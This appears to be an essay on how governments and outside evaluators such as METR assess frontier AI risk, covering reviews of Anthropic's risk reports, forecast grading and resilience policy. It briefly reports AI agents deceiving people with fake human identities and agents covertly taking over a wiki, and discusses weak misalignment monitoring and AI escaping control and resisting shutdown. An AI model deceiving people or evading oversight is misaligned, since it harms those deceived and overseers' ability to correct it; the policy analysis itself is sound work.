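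The British and American institutes are government offices rather than panels of outsiders. They can run a model and see what it does, which is the kind of measurement that helped the Defense Science Board (DSB) in 1996. For example, *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident during the British institute's security tests in which AI agents created fake human identities and used them to deceive people. But both institutes have relied mainly on voluntary agreements with the companies, which can limit what the testers see.

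### What an outside reviewer could see at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic twice in the autumn of 2026, with different access each time. Governments use METR's work, and its president testified to the US Senate in September.

Anthropic periodically publishes an assessment of the dangers of its own models. Its *Risk Report* of August 2026 argues at length that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing.

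The reviewers agreed that the risk had probably been low in July, but they called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Reading a private document therefore helped them find weaknesses that other outsiders could not see. But they could not check it against the company's data, so they would probably not have noticed if Anthropic had overlooked or omitted something important.

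METR had much better access for its next study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no money. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

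The public could see very little of the basis for this estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the information could help other AI developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently. JASON's secret studies are also closed to the public, but the officials who commission them can usually ask to see the evidence. A government that relies on METR's published assessment may have seen no more of the evidence than any other reader.

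The access did expose a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. In August the company publicly wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less sure, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was accurate if the indicator was right, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to 2.

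### Practices that the record supports

Advice to governments should separate findings about current AI from forecasts. JASON's 2017 finding that general AI was not advancing rapidly gave the Pentagon little basis for judging how long that would remain true. METR's October review was more useful because it gave a reason for the low risk that readers can monitor. If the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, the finding stops being valid as they become more capable.

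Advisers could also name in advance the measurement that would make them withdraw a finding, though this is difficult. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Reviewers with extensive access to the company's data still could not settle the question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims that outsiders can verify or falsify.

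**Dates and probabilities.** The 2026 International AI Safety Report treats it as plausible that by 2030 progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This reflects the uncertainty, but almost no outcome could prove it wrong. Words like "plausible" are also less precise than numerical probabilities. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

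A common way to grade a probability is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best average score by giving the probability they believe, so the rule discourages them from overstating or understating their confidence.

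A serious objection to estimating the probability of human extinction is that nobody can check the estimate, and that a number gives a guess false authority. Panels can avoid this by forecasting nearer events, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by a certain date. They also need to define the event precisely. *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, a 2024 paper by Bengio, cited a forecasting website where the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2027 was over 20%. Less than a month before that deadline, people who agree about what AI can do still disagree about whether it counts as AGI.

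The Army waited 16 years to grade STAR21, and most of the defense panels' reports never got a systematic check. Grading takes little work, but it takes many forecasts to learn much from it. If a panel gives each of 20 independent events an 80% chance, it should expect 16 to happen, but by luck alone the number could easily be anywhere from 13 to 19. With 100 events, the likely range is 72 to 88, which is narrow enough to expose a panel whose 80% forecasts come true only 60% of the time. Events in AI are not independent, since one breakthrough can change the outcome of many forecasts at once, so a panel would need even more forecasts.

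If a forecast is detailed enough, readers can begin to grade it early. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, described how much AI would speed up AI research at different dates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the scenario with METR's estimate for Anthropic and found that progress was several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) The comparison is rough because METR measured progress mainly by test scores, while the scenario described the pace of research.

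Grading forecasts could tempt a panel to make only easy ones. The sponsor can prevent this by choosing some of the questions and comparing the panel's scores with those of a simple method, such as extending a trend. Somebody outside the panel should grade the forecasts, under rules that the panel and the sponsor accept beforehand.

**Publishing dissent.** The signed appendices of 1984 recorded the members' disagreement but let DARPA cite only the optimists. It would be better for members to write down their estimates privately before discussing them, and for the panel to publish the whole range. Anonymity might be necessary on a body like the UN panel, where members could face pressure from their governments, but it would prevent readers from learning which members forecast well. A panel could publish the estimates without names and add the names later with its members' consent.

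Advice to governments on AI risk should be revised often. In 2025 METR found that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a year-old report understates the length by a factor of about 3.3. A study that took four years, as STAR21 did, would understate it by a factor of more than 100 on the day it came out.

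The International AI Safety Report has adapted to this. Its first edition appeared in January 2025, and a "Key Update" followed in October, four months before the second edition, according to the online encyclopedia entry *International AI Safety Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four companies, covered just one month. But writing a full report takes experts away from research, and a panel that revises its forecasts constantly may react to noise. It seems sensible to publish the long report once a year and update a short list of measurements and probabilities every few months. The panel should also keep the old versions online so that people can grade them.

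The evidence for requiring sponsors to reply to a panel's findings is weaker, because none of the sponsors in the eight cases had to. A required reply would at least show which findings officials accepted. One model is Britain's Climate Change Act, which requires the government to respond to its independent climate committee's annual progress report by a fixed date.

The international AI bodies avoid policy recommendations, which makes it harder to demand a reply from governments. A government could still be asked to say whether it accepts each main finding and which of its plans depend on that finding being true. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is unlikely to agree to answer a UN panel that it voted against creating. National institutes have a better chance of getting answers from their own governments.

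### Why the defense record is an imperfect guide

The Air Force learned in 1953 that a light thermonuclear warhead was feasible, about six years before it had a missile to carry one. That was long enough for officials to hold several reviews, reorganize the program and spend a great deal of money. Governments may have much less time to respond to AI.

A warning is useful only if

time from first sign to harm > time to detect the sign + time to respond

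Suppose a dangerous ability is fully developed nine months after its first measurable sign, testers need three months from that sign to confirm it, and a new law then takes two years. The law would come into force 18 months after the ability had developed, even if the testers' warning was correct. Better forecasting could make the warning earlier, but governments could also respond faster by preparing measures in advance.

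A late warning about computer security still had some value in 2013, because the Pentagon could repair systems that intruders had already entered. A warning would be too late if an AI system had already escaped human control and could prevent people from shutting it off. Governments would have no chance to learn from that first failure, and an advisory body's record on smaller events might be weak evidence of its ability to foresee it.

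Delays in disclosure make the problem worse. Moody reports that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on tasks, and that the company seems to have known about this for many months before the public did. A panel that relied on published research could not have considered the incident during those months. Painter told senators that policymakers need reliable information about what people have actually observed from AI systems (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). This is a more modest request than asking for a forecast, and such information would have helped most of the defense panels too.

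The defense panels also mostly forecast what machines would be able to do, whereas AI advisers have to forecast harm, which depends on who uses the machines, what those users want and how well other people defend themselves. The closest precedent is the 1996 task force on computer security, but its good record is based on only two forecasts.

### Should AI policy depend on forecasts?

If forecasts of disruptive technology are as unreliable as STAR21's grades suggest, governments could try to rely on them less. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover, is the most neglected defense against AI risks and "must become central". They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, it would be unwise to depend on keeping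 such models out of the wrong hands or on making every model safe. They also think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, which would leave time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor set out much of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

The defense record supports part of this argument well. The panels often omitted the technology that mattered most, such as satellite guidance in 1976 or neural networks in 2012, and resilience can help against threats that nobody predicted. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent.

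But resilience costs money, so governments still have to decide what to protect first. In 2013 the DSB chose the nuclear forces by judging which attackers were most dangerous and which losses would be worst. The same problem arises in power, water and transportation. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. A regulator who wants to respond has to forecast where AI will be most important in a few years.

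Governments may also neglect resilience for the same reasons they neglect warnings. The 1996 task force recommended a minimum emergency network, which was in effect a resilience measure, and the Pentagon gave it no significant funding.

Kapoor and colleagues still see some use for forecasting evidence. They plan frequent tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of AI that improves itself. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that the agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues therefore disagree with more alarmed researchers partly about which measurements are informative. METR's estimate of a doubled pace concerned well-specified tasks, on which Kapoor and colleagues agree that progress has been rapid.

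Bengio draws almost the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. He accepts that research obstacles could delay AGI by years or decades, but argues that the possible harm justifies major efforts to reduce the risk "even if we think that the likelihood of catastrophes is small". Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues go further in *The Problem* (2025). They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They still call for aggressive policies to prevent anyone from building it, because they expect it to cause human extinction if developers use anything like current methods.

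These arguments depend less on dates than a missile program did. If a precaution is worth taking whether the danger comes in 3 years or 15, a forecaster who is wrong by a decade has done little damage. They still depend on probabilities. A precaution is worth its cost C if the chance of the disaster is greater than

C / (r × L)

where L is the loss from the disaster and r is the share of the risk that the precaution removes. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a program of testing and security would halve the risk. If the program costs $1 billion, it is worth buying at any probability above 0.2%. If it costs $200 billion, the probability has to be above 40%. A very rough forecast is therefore enough to justify cheap precautions, while expensive ones need a better forecast or a much larger possible loss.

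Supporters of strict limits reply that human extinction would be a far greater loss than $1 trillion, so very costly precautions are worthwhile even if extinction is unlikely. The arithmetic is correct, but an enormous loss can justify almost any policy if nobody has to show that the danger is real. Supporters of the hafnium bomb used a similar argument when they suggested that Russia might be ahead in a weapon that would transform warfare. JASON was right to ask first whether the weapon could work. The evidence for AI risk is stronger than the evidence for the hafnium bomb was, because AI already exists, keeps improving and has behaved in ways its developers did not intend. But this behavior doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

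Precautions can also increase other risks. A country's leaders might regard racing to build AGI before their adversaries as a precaution, but Bengio warns that this could make both a loss of human control and a dangerous concentration of power more likely.

Governments could combine the two approaches by preparing costly measures now and applying them only when an agreed measurement reaches a set level. They would then not need to forecast the date correctly, but they would rely heavily on the measurement. METR was uncertain whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold, which suggests that governments would also need to decide in advance who makes the final judgment and what happens when the evidence is unclear.
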